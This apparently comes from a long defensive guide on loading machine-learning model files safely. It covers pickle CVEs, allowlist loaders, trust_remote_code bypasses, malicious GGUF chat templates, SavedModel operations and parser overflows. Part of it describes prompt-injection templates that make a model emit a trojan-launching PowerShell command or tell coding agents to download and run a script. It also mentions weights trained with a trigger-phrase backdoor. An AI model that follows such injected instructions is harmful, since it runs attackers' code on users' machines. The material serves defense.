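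Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, which affects versions before 2.10.0. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) dates the advisory to January 27, 2026, and gives a severity of 8.8. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the loader let SETITEM and SETITEMS act on objects that weren't dictionaries, and it didn't check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data in the archive. In the 2.6.0 code, SETITEM writes into whatever object is on top of the stack without checking that it is a dictionary.

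Both mistakes can corrupt memory, meaning that a program writes outside the space reserved for an object. If a file declares 1,000 numbers but supplies only 10, code that relies on the declared size could access 990 positions that belong to something else. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to run code without naming a forbidden function, so a stricter allowlist would not have prevented this flaw.

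Operating systems may supply older versions of PyTorch. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 in the bookworm release and 2.6.0 in trixie as vulnerable. A team that installs PyTorch through the system's package manager should check the distribution's security tracker.

Besides `torch.load`, PyTorch has other loaders, including `torch.export.load`, which opens exported models in the PT2 format. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) describes a deserialization flaw, with a public exploit, in how version 2.10.0 loads PT2 files. The flaw's severity score is only 1.9 because the attack requires local access, but a malicious file that someone downloads and opens might meet that condition. As late as version 2.12.0, `torch.export.load` read weights by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which overrides the new restrictive default.

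In October 2025, PyTorch added a warning that `weights_only` doesn't protect against denial of service, and that memory corruption may still be possible. A file can also load without errors and cause damage later. For example, a program might use a loaded list of positions to build a sparse tensor, which stores only some of its values. If the positions lie outside the tensor, the program may read or write the wrong memory.

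### When ordinary models fail to load

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the allowlist blocks legitimate models. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models and were able to examine 1,426. In 219 of those, or 15.4 percent, at least one file referenced a function or class that `weights_only` refuses by default. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The files referenced 36 different functions and classes outside the allowlist, many from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

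Some library developers have turned the restriction off for all their users. Flair, a library for processing text, needs classes that aren't on PyTorch's list, so its loading function disables `weights_only`. A user who calls `SequenceTagger.load` never sees the setting. One of the models loaded this way has over a million downloads.

A program can also lose the protection when its PyTorch installation is old. The wrapper in onnxruntime's *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls* requests the restricted loader, but if PyTorch is too old to have one, the wrapper falls back on the default behavior of `torch.load`, which is unrestricted pickle. Stopping with an error would be safer, because an operator would then notice the old version.

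An operator can force a library such as Flair to use the restricted loader without editing the library's code. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 applies that loader to every `torch.load` call, even one that passes `weights_only=False`. Flair's models then fail to load, which at least makes the risk visible. The variable has no effect on PyTorch versions without a restricted loader, so old installations still need an upgrade.

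The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` restores the old default for every `torch.load` call that doesn't specify `weights_only`. A developer may have added it to keep code working after the upgrade to PyTorch 2.6 and then forgotten it, so it is worth searching for in container images and startup scripts.

### Policies derived from a library's source code

PyTorch's allowlist is the same for every library. PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, instead creates a separate policy for each library by analyzing its source code. The idea is that a harmless file needs only the functions and classes that rebuild the expected kind of model. The analysis works as follows:

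1. It puts the expected model class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, the policy allows files to import and call the function that the method returns. The types of that function's arguments join the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, the policy allows files to import the class but not to call it as a function. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes join the queue.
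4. The analysis repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Suppose a library defines a class `Model` with a `Tensor` attribute, and the `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. The policy allows a file to import `Model` and `read_weights_to_tensor`, but to call only `read_weights_to_tensor`. A file that tries to call `print` violates the policy.

Python variables can change type while a program runs, so the analysis sometimes misses a class that a model legitimately uses. When a file refers to anything outside the policy, PickleBall therefore inserts a placeholder and raises an error only if something later calls the placeholder or reads from it. Many Flair models contain training records, such as optimizer settings, that aren't needed to run the model. PickleBall can load these models because the placeholders stay unused.

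Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted a model as loaded only if it gave the same result on a test input as it did with ordinary pickle.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence_transformers | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
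| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ten other libraries | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| All | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of libraries. PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries whose models `weights_only` always rejects. PickleBall does slightly worse than `weights_only` on MeloTTS, which loads another pickle while the model is running. Most of the failures with the two YOLO libraries occur because the files refer to the same class by different names, such as `models.common.Conv` and `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, and the policy contains only one of them.

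Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious models in the test. Earlier searches with scanners had found 82 of them, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners. None was designed to defeat an allowlist, so the result is good evidence that the loaders stop common attacks but weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who has read the policy.

The policies allow such an attacker between 767 and 1,816 imports and between 61 and 64 function calls, while the harmless models from any one library used at most 63 imports and 11 calls. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that combines permitted calls to do harm, but they haven't ruled one out.

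PickleBall also takes some work to set up. The researchers had to change roughly 10 to 100 lines of source code in each of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis could process them. Generating a policy takes a median of 14 seconds and is necessary only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading compared with pickle's Python implementation. The difference may be larger compared with the faster C implementation that programs normally use.

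### How a JSON description can call a function

Replacing pickle with JSON doesn't remove the need for an allowlist. A Keras archive describes a layer with an entry like this one, which leaves out some fields:

```json
{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 10}}
```

The loader imports the module, finds `Dense` in it, and calls it to create a layer with ten outputs. The JSON contains only text, but the loader uses that text to choose a Python object and call it, much as the pickle machine does with GLOBAL and REDUCE. If the loader doesn't check that the name belongs to a layer, the file's author can make it call a different function.

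Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six flaws that each allowed arbitrary code execution.

| Loader | CVE | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | The loader accepted an ordinary Python function in place of a layer. | Version 3.9 allows imports only from a few trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | A Lambda layer could call Keras's internal functions, including one that turns safe mode off. | Keras accepts only objects of its saveable type and blocks several internal functions. Version 3.11.3 includes these checks. |
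| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | For models in the old HDF5 format, the loader ignored `safe_mode=True` without a warning. | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to HDF5 as well. |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | The loader checked the type that a file declared, but not which attribute of the object the file requested. | Version 0.12.0 compares the declared type with the real object and shows the attribute to the user for approval. |
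| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | The loader checked a full name but used only the last part, so it could call a different function from the one the user had approved. | Version 0.12.0 requires the module name to match the one that the loader uses. |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | When generating a model's documentation page, Skops opened any file that wasn't a ZIP archive with joblib, which runs pickles without restriction. | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's explicit permission. |

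The first Keras fix shows the danger of allowing whole modules. It stopped files from importing most functions from outside Keras but left nearly all of Keras available, including the function that disables safe mode. PyTorch's list of individually allowed functions and classes is less flexible but much easier to review.

Skops normally asks the user to approve unfamiliar types before loading. This check works only if the user sees exactly what the loader will use. Because of two flaws, fixed in version 0.12.0, even a careful reviewer could have approved a harmless name while the loader used something else.

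Before this research, the catalog had no CVE for the `.keras` format or for safe mode, but that did not mean they were safe. In January 2025, the Keras developers fixed a loader that allowed pickles inside NumPy weight files, but they did not publish an advisory. A user had reported the problem on a bug bounty site in February 2024, and the site appears to have rejected the report. A team that upgrades only when a CVE appears would have missed the fix.

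Many users also stay on old versions. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but version 2.15.0 still had 1.1 million downloads and version 2.13.1 had 900,000. Both date from 2023. Automated builds inflate these figures, but the downloads of old versions also suggest that many build scripts still specify one.

### Whether safe mode is a security boundary

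Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw to Google's open-source security team, which marked it as infeasible to fix. The team replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", because it didn't consider the mode reliable enough. A security boundary is a barrier whose failure the vendor treats as a vulnerability. The team added that the Keras developers might see things differently. After the researchers contacted the developers directly, the developers extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

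The Keras team was right to fix the flaw, since exploiting it took only an HDF5 file with a malicious Lambda layer, and a user who had turned safe mode on had no way of knowing that it did nothing. Google's warning still applies to the fixed version because Keras rebuilds a wide range of Python objects from names in a file. A defender should assume that someone will find another gap.

Users seem to trust the setting far more than Google does. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people without telling them the subject was security, and analyzed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Respondents rated how comfortable they felt with each of four short loading scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10.

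| Script | Average comfort | Respondents concerned about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Safe mode blocks some attacks, so it is reasonable to feel more comfortable with it on. It is more worrying that only eight respondents still mentioned code execution. Four of them worked in cybersecurity, and the other four were among the 44 respondents from other fields.

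Safe mode also raised comfort by 3.3 points, compared with 1.1 for `weights_only`, although PyTorch's allowlist is narrower. The word "safe" may explain part of the difference. The researchers also told respondents that with `weights_only=True` they would have to supply the model's code separately, which some may have seen as a risk. The survey can't separate these two explanations. It was also small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and professional contacts, so the averages may not hold for practitioners in general.

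### Choosing a loader

A team that loads decrypted models can choose and configure a loader as follows:

1. Identify the format from the file's contents, since Skops once sent files to joblib based on their contents, whatever their extension. Refuse any format that the service doesn't expect.
2. If the publisher offers the same weights in a tensor-only format, use that version.
3. For a PyTorch checkpoint, pass `weights_only=True` explicitly and also set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which covers calls inside other libraries. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, recommends a tool called TorchFix for finding calls that don't specify the setting.
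4. For Keras, leave safe mode on and reject models with Lambda layers. If the team already has the code for the architecture, it can load only the weights.
5. For Skops, have someone read the list of unfamiliar types before approving it. A program that passes the output of `get_untrusted_types()` straight to `load()` approves whatever the file names.
6. If the restricted loader rejects a model that the team needs, consider a policy tailored to the library, as in PickleBall, or convert the model on an isolated machine.
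7. Check the versions below at startup, and stop if the installed version is older.

| Loader | Minimum version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `torch.load` | 2.10.0 | Version 2.6.0 fixes CVE-2025-32434, and 2.10.0 also fixes CVE-2026-24747. |
| Keras | 3.11.3 | It includes the fixes for all the Keras flaws above. |
| Skops | 0.13.0 | It includes the fixes for all the Skops flaws above. |

These are minimum versions for the flaws described here, and newer advisories may require later ones. A startup check should compare each part of the version as a number. A text comparison would rank 2.10.0 below 2.6.0, because "1" sorts before "6".

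Users are most likely to bypass the check when a model won't load and they are in a hurry. According to PyTorch's error message, rerunning the call with `weights_only=False` will probably work but should be done only with a file from a trusted source. A valid authentication tag and the company's own signature don't make the source of a downloaded model trustworthy.

In version 2.6.0, PyTorch makes the same suggestion even when a file names the `os` module, which gives access to the operating system. The useful information comes later in the message:

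| Text in the error | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "was not an allowed global by default" | The file names a function or class outside the allowlist. | Read its source code. If it only builds data, approve it for this one load with `safe_globals`. |
| "whose module os is blocked" | The file names something that a model has no ordinary reason to use. | Quarantine the file and investigate where it came from. |
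| "Can only build Tensor, Parameter, OrderedDict" | The file creates an object of an unapproved type, often a NumPy data type. | Approve that specific type if the model needs it. |
| "with TorchScript archives" | The file contains a program as well as weights. | Ask the publisher for the weights alone. |
| "Unsupported operand" | The pickle uses an opcode that the loader doesn't support, perhaps because another program saved it. | Find out how the file was saved before trying another loader. |

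PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists the unapproved names in a file without loading it, so a reviewer can see them together. The function can miss types that appear only during loading, such as NumPy's data types, so the loader may report another error even after the reviewer has approved everything on the list.

Old checkpoints that contain a whole model, not just its weights, are the hardest to load safely. PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for these. This setting is acceptable for a model the company trained itself, if it can confirm that nobody has changed the file since. For any other model, the company can load the file once on an isolated machine with no keys or network access, save only the tensors to a new file, and encrypt that file for production.

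## Formats without pickle and the threats that remain in them

A format without pickle removes the function calls that make pickle dangerous. Four such formats are in common use, and an attacker can still exploit each of them.

| Format | What the file holds | What it excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Tensors and a description of them | Code, function names, and bytes after the last tensor | Data hidden in the weights, and code or templates in neighboring files |
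| GGUF | Tensors, settings and a chat template | Python objects and function names | Harmful templates, bytes after the last tensor, and false sizes that cause errors in the parser |
| ONNX | A graph of mathematical operations, and weights | Python objects, and standard operations that open files or connections | Paths to external weight files, and custom operations if the application has installed a library for them |
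| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, and weights | Pickled Python objects | Operations that read files, write files or use the network |

An ONNX model can store its weights in external files, whose location the model file gives as a path. A loader that doesn't confine this path to the model's own folder may read other files on the machine. Version 1.13.0 of the Python `onnx` package introduced a fix (CVE-2022-25882), but it was incomplete, and version 1.16.0 repaired it (CVE-2024-27318).

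### Code beside the weights

A safetensors file needs separate code for the model's architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes this code for the well-known architectures. The publisher of a new one can put Python files in the model's repository and name them in `config.json`, in a field called `auto_map`:

```json
{
  "model_type": "toy",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_toy.ToyConfig",
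    "AutoModel": "modeling_toy.ToyModel"
  }
}
```

Transformers runs such files only if the user agrees, normally by passing `trust_remote_code=True`. Loading then works as follows:

1. The library reads `config.json` and finds `auto_map`.
2. It copies `configuration_toy.py` into a cache and imports it, which runs every statement at the top level of the file.
3. It does the same with `modeling_toy.py` and builds a model without trained weights.
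4. It opens the weight file and fills in the tensors.

If `configuration_toy.py` begins with `print("hello from the configuration")`, the greeting appears in step 2. A library that decrypts the weights itself does so in step 4, so it checks the tag after the code has run. The code runs in the same process that later receives the key and the plaintext.

CryptoTensors and Tensorizer don't encrypt `config.json`, so someone who can write to the model's folder could add an `auto_map` field and a Python file without touching the encrypted weights. If the service has `trust_remote_code` on, it will run that file. To prevent this, the owner's signature has to cover every file in the folder, and the server has to verify it before step 1.

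Relatively few models need custom code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74 percent) and in 4.65 percent of repositories on ModelScope, another model-sharing site. A company that turns the setting on for all its models therefore accepts a risk that very few of them require.

In the study, four tools that Hugging Face uses or that its users commonly run, including PickleScan and ModelScan, reported nothing in the code that executes during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, since these tools mainly look for payloads inside serialized model files. Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for insecure patterns, flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories, most often for unsafe deserialization. Custom code can use pickle even when the model's weights are in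 safetensors.

The fake Llama model that JFrog investigated in November 2026 used `auto_map` as well as pickle. According to ThreatRoundup, its `config.json` pointed to the attacker's Python files, so the credential stealer ran before the loader read any weights. PyTorch's restricted loader does not block this route. Five hours later the same account published a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A scanner that examines only weight files would find nothing to check in such a repository, although a person should find it odd that it has Python files and no weights.

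### Flaws in the consent check

Custom code should never run when `trust_remote_code` is off, but in 2026 researchers disclosed several ways it ran anyway. Three of the CVEs concern Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. The fix and the CVE numbers came out in the spring, and Zaban and Shani (2026) published the details in *FaceHugger* in July.

| CVE | Severity | Cause |
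|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | When the user left an option unset, the loader turned Python's empty value into text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The consent check didn't treat that file as custom code. |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The library checked the configuration in one request and downloaded the files in another. The repository could change in between. |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check was part of the download function, so code that came by another route skipped it. |

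An attacker who controls a popular repository can exploit the second flaw, even though the gap between the requests was only about 0.3 seconds, by repeatedly switching the files briefly and then switching them back. If a repository has 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of 0.35 downloads are in that gap at any moment, so about three switches in ten would catch at least one user.

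The third flaw, in Diffusers, matters most to owners of encrypted models. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), lists three variants, two of which involve loading from a local folder. Diffusers checked for consent to run custom code only in its download function, which it never called when loading locally. A service that decrypts a model into a temporary folder and loads it from there therefore skips the check. One variant needed only a custom component file in the folder and a reference to it in the configuration.

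Version 0.38.0 fixes all three CVEs by moving the check into the function that loads every custom module, whether from the Hub or from disk. This is better than blocking each trick separately, because the check will also apply to any new route to that function.

Transformers had a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that didn't involve `auto_map`. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the library copied values from `config.json` onto internal objects without checking which settings a file was allowed to change. One internal setting selects the attention kernel, which is optimized code for one of the model's main computations. A malicious configuration could set it to a repository, and Transformers would download and import Python code from that repository even with `trust_remote_code=False`. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists version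 5.3.0 as the fix.

Underhill reports about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions. That figure overstates the exposure, because automated builds download the same version many times and the attack also requires an optional package, `kernels`. But `kernels` is common on GPU servers, which are the machines most likely to hold valuable models.

Another Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected the loading of LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to GCVE, the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own `config.json`. Whoever wrote that file could in effect consent to running remote code on the user's behalf.

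*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder problem. The note, VU#456290, comes from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 download `custom_generate/generate.py` and save it in the module cache before asking for consent. If the user declines, the library doesn't run the file but leaves it on disk. CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might pick up the file where programs reuse cache paths. It knew of no patch when it published the note on September 1, so it advises users to inspect or clear `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` from time to time.

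### Loading custom code safely

Transformers may run different code from what the user read and agreed to run. Zaban and Shani found that in some cases it looks up the newest version of the Python file after the user has consented, prints a warning if the file has changed, and runs it anyway. Passing `revision` with the full hash of a reviewed commit prevents this. A branch name such as `main` doesn't, because the branch can change. If `auto_map` refers to code in a different repository, `code_revision` must also specify a commit there.

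A missing local folder can also cause the loader to download a model from the internet. According to Checkmarx, a software security company, if a program asks for a path such as `checkpoints/model-name` and the folder doesn't exist, the library may treat the path as a Hugging Face account and model name. It may then download a stranger's model from an account called `checkpoints`. On a server that decrypts models into a working folder, a failed decryption could leave the folder missing and trigger this download. Using either an absolute path or `local_files_only=True` prevents it.

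The simplest arrangement for a production service is never to contact the Hub. The team reads the Python files once, stores them with the model, signs the whole folder, and loads it from an absolute path. If Transformers already supports the architecture, the team can delete the custom files and leave `trust_remote_code` off.

### Chat templates and bytes after the last tensor

Before every answer, the runtime (the program that runs the model) applies a chat template. The template is written in Jinja, a language for filling in text. In a GGUF file it is one of the settings, while in a safetensors model it is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. A malicious template can add instructions that don't appear in the chat window.

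On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Düzgün attributes the models to two accounts in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the Malspark project's website.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two models on November 22 and 24. Each contained a Windows remote access trojan after the last tensor, where runtimes don't read. On November 26 the account changed the chat templates. From then on the attack worked like this:

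1. The user downloads the model. The trojan is now on the disk, as unused bytes in a large file.
2. The runtime loads the model. It reads only the parts of the file that the header describes, so the trojan doesn't run.
3. The user asks a question. The template adds a hidden instruction, and the model begins its answer with a PowerShell command.
4. The user copies the command and runs it. The command extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it.

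Only step 4 runs the malware. The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, its template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access might follow the instruction and run the script, but a model that can only produce text could at most display the instruction.

Hugging Face's download counts include repeated and automated downloads, and nobody knows how many users or agents ran the commands, so the word "victims" in the report's title is too strong. The scan may also have missed malicious models, because it could find only the patterns it searched for. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, counts 226,310 GGUF repositories, which makes the five about one in 45,000. Hugging Face has disabled them, but one copy was still available on Ollama's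 site a day after the report.

Because Mir2k delayed the change by a few days, a reviewer who read the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong with it, and an automatic update the next day would have brought in the new one. A recorded hash of the approved file would have exposed the change.

A defender can find trailing bytes without recognizing what they are:

extra bytes = file size − (start of the data section + end of the farthest tensor)

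Suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes after that. The file should be about 4,006,000,000 bytes long. If it is 4,017,470,000 bytes long, no tensor accounts for 11,470,000 of them, which is roughly the size of the trojan. At GGUF's default alignment, ordinary padding accounts for at most 31 of those bytes. This calculation requires reading the unencrypted header, so it can only be done before encryption or after decryption.

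Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, looks for extra bytes and suspicious templates and can write a clean file with the same weights. The clean file has a different hash, so it needs a new signature. Safetensors files don't need such a check because the loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly.

Templates are short enough for a person to read. Comparing a template with the one from the base model's original publisher helps, since fine-tuning usually doesn't require changing it. If the runtime allows it, an operator can supply a reviewed template to use instead of the one in the file.

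A more direct attack uses a template written to escape from Jinja and run Python code. JFrog's fake Llama model contained one. ThreatRoundup reports that Transformers blocks this attack by rendering templates in a sandbox, but that servers using plain Jinja don't. On such a server, the code would run when the template is rendered, without any action by a user or agent. The attack doesn't apply to the C++ runtimes people typically use for GGUF, because their template engines don't run on Python.

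### Operations inside a SavedModel

A TensorFlow SavedModel is a folder whose main file, `saved_model.pb`, describes a computation graph, which specifies the operations the model performs and how data flows between them. Most operations are mathematical, such as multiplying two matrices, but a graph can also include operations that read files, write files or send data over a network.

TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs, tells users to assume that an untrusted SavedModel effectively executes arbitrary code, and recommends running such models in a sandbox. Checkpoints that contain only the values of variables are less dangerous, but they can still cause harm in some programs. For example, if a program uses a text variable from the checkpoint to build a file path, the checkpoint's author can choose which file the program opens.

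The policy also means that TensorFlow's developers don't treat a harmful SavedModel as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. There will be no CVE and no fixed version, so updating TensorFlow does not protect against a model that uses the operations as designed.

The obvious operations to search for are `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* explains how a model could use them to read a list of the machine's users or replace the file of keys that controls remote logins. It adds that many legitimate models read their input with `ReadFile`, so a reviewer has to check the path as well as the operation.

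A scanner that searches for only two TensorFlow functions can miss attacks that use others. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 1,083 functions that TensorFlow 2.15.0 can save inside a model, some with little-known abilities to access files or the network. They used 20 of these functions to build four attacks, including one that leaked a file and one that opened a command shell. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the four.

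Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used a language model to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 and also found unexpected capabilities in operations meant for printing, debugging or preparing data. Their two sample attacks are less convincing than these findings, because both route data through `tf.py_function`. TensorFlow doesn't save the Python function behind that operation in the graph, so that step would probably fail on another computer. The risk remains, however, because the file and network operations are saved in the graph.

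JFrog says an attack would happen when the model is loaded, while Nabeel and Starov say it would happen when someone first uses the model. The operations in JFrog's own examples fit the later timing, because they belong to the function that computes a prediction. But a SavedModel can also contain initialization operations that TensorFlow runs during loading, for example to fill a lookup table from a file. Because an attack could happen at either time, a defender should keep the model isolated during loading and for as long as it is in use.

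The timing also affects how to inspect a model. JFrog's inspection script first loads the model with TensorFlow, which could run the initialization operations. The following code parses the file and lists its operations without loading the model:

```python
from tensorflow.core.protobuf import saved_model_pb2

model = saved_model_pb2.SavedModel()
with open("saved_model.pb", "rb") as f:
    model.ParseFromString(f.read())

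operations = set()
for part in model.meta_graphs:
    graph = part.graph_def
    operations.update(node.op for node in graph.node)
    for function in graph.library.function:
        operations.update(node.op for node in function.node_def)
print(sorted(operations))
```

The inner loop matters because TensorFlow 2 puts most of a model's work into functions. Ordinary models contain a few file operations, such as `SaveV2` and `RestoreV2`, which save and restore their own weights. Because TensorFlow has so many operations, an allowlist works better than a denylist here as well. A team can build and save the same architecture itself, then look closely at any operations that appear only in the downloaded model. If it already has the code for the architecture, it can load just the weights without loading the downloaded graph.

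### Memory errors in parsers

CVE-2026-24747 in PyTorch included a memory error caused by a false size in the file. Parsers for formats without pickle can have the same flaw.

The most serious recent case is in Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally. Versions before 0.17.1 accepted GGUF files in which a tensor's declared position and size went beyond the end of the file, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The error took effect when the server quantized the model, that is, converted its weights to fewer bits:

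1. An attacker sends the server a GGUF file that declares, say, a tensor of 10 megabytes but supplies only one.
2. The server reads the one megabyte and continues into about nine megabytes of its own memory.
3. It writes everything into the new model as if it were weights.
4. The attacker tells the server to upload the new model to a registry that the attacker controls, and reads the memory contents from there.

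The stolen memory could include API keys, environment variables, system prompts and other users' conversations. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that the standard version of Ollama requires no login for the creation and upload requests. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) estimates that the flaw affects more than 300,000 servers. The attacker runs no code on the server, but if the server decrypts models, reading its memory may be enough to get the decryption key.

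The correct test for a tensor looks trivial. If the data section has *L* bytes, and a tensor starts at offset *o* and has size *s*, then *o* + *s* must not exceed *L*. But programs commonly store these values as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. With *o* = 2⁶⁴ − 16 and *s* = 32, the sum wraps to 16 and passes the test. A safe parser avoids the addition:

*s* ≤ *L* and *o* ≤ *L* − *s*

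Multiplying a tensor's dimensions can cause an integer overflow. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns has 2⁶⁴ elements, a count that wraps to zero in a 64-bit integer, so a program that doesn't check for overflow would reserve no memory for it. CVE-2025-53630 describes an integer overflow in the GGUF reader of llama.cpp, the program GGUF was created for. The overflow allowed reads and writes outside the reserved memory, and such writes can let an attacker run code.

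A loader's programming language offers some protection but no guarantee. The reference loader for safetensors is written in Rust, which checks array bounds automatically. Go normally makes such checks too, but the faulty source files in Ollama are written in Go.

Authentication helps more here than it does against a pickle written by a malicious author. If the server checks the tag and the signature before parsing, an attacker who can only alter the stored ciphertext cannot get an altered file to the parser. The remaining risk comes from files that the owner accepted from outside and then encrypted. The server should use a current version of the parser for those files, and a service that doesn't need models from its users should not let them upload any.

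### What the weights can hide

A valid file with correct sizes and a clean template can still contain unwanted data in the weights themselves. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the low bits of a model's weights. In a model with seven billion bfloat16 weights, the lowest bits can hold 875 megabytes in total, and changing the lowest bit of a normal weight alters its value by less than one percent. The hidden data does nothing until other code extracts and runs it, so the useful defense is to keep such code off the machine. Rounding the weights to fewer bits destroys any data in the discarded bits, but it may not remove behavior that someone trained into the model, such as a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. No check of the file will reveal such behavior, because the weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary format. Testers have to look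 for it by running the model, and they may not try the phrase that triggers it.

### Converting a pickle file to safetensors

For a PyTorch checkpoint that contains a plain dictionary of tensors, conversion takes only a few lines:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import load_file, save_file

old = torch.load("model.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
save_file({name: t.detach().clone().contiguous() for name, t in old.items()},
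          "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})

def raw(t):
    return t.detach().contiguous().flatten().view(torch.uint8)

new = load_file("model.safetensors")
if old.keys() != new.keys():
    raise ValueError("the tensor names differ")
for name, t in old.items():
    u = new[name]
    if t.dtype != u.dtype or t.shape != u.shape or not torch.equal(raw(t), raw(u)):
        raise ValueError(f"{name} differs")
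```

The second half reads the new file back and compares names, data types, shapes and bytes. Comparing bytes rather than numbers distinguishes 0 from −0 and avoids false alarms over NaN ("not a number") values, which PyTorch never treats as equal to themselves. The comparison needs no tolerance because the conversion should not change any bits.

Many checkpoints hold more than weights. If `old` has entries such as `"model"`, `"optimizer"` and `"epoch"`, the code stops with an error, and the developer has to select the dictionary that contains the weights. Some language models use one tensor for both their first and last layers. Safetensors does not allow two names in a saved file to share memory, so the code makes a separate copy for each name. This uses some extra disk space but leaves the values unchanged.

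The comparison is sufficient if `weights_only=True` accepted the file, because the restricted loader doesn't run the author's code. It proves less if the file needed an unrestricted load on an isolated machine. Malicious code in the pickle could have changed the weights while the loader was building them, as in Trail of Bits' demonstrations. Both sides of the comparison would then match because they contain the same altered values.

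In that case, a second machine can compare the safetensors file with the raw numbers in the original archive's `data/` folder and never open the pickle:

```python
import hashlib, json, zipfile

def digest(data):
    return hashlib.sha256(data).digest()

with zipfile.ZipFile("model.pt") as z:
    original = {digest(z.read(name)) for name in z.namelist() if "/data/" in name}

with open("model.safetensors", "rb") as f:
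    n = int.from_bytes(f.read(8), "little")
    header = json.loads(f.read(n))
    header.pop("__metadata__", None)
    for name, info in header.items():
        start, end = info["data_offsets"]
        f.seek(8 + n + start)
        if digest(f.read(end - start)) not in original:
            print("no match:", name)
```

A tensor can lack a match without any tampering, because a model may use only part of a stored block or store a matrix in a different order. Someone then has to examine those tensors individually. The check also doesn't cover names, so it would miss code that swapped two layers of the same shape. Building the model from trusted source code and comparing its outputs with published results would probably catch a swap.

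Casey and colleagues report that some models performed worse after conversion, which is a reason to run such a test in any case. Loading with `strict=False` is a common cause of trouble because it makes PyTorch ignore missing or unexpected names. A layer whose weights are missing then keeps its random starting values, and the model runs badly without an error. With the default, `strict=True`, PyTorch raises an error and stops loading.

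Once the checks pass, the owner can remove the old pickle from the production folder, then sign and encrypt the safetensors file together with its configuration and template.

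## Scanning a model that is stored encrypted

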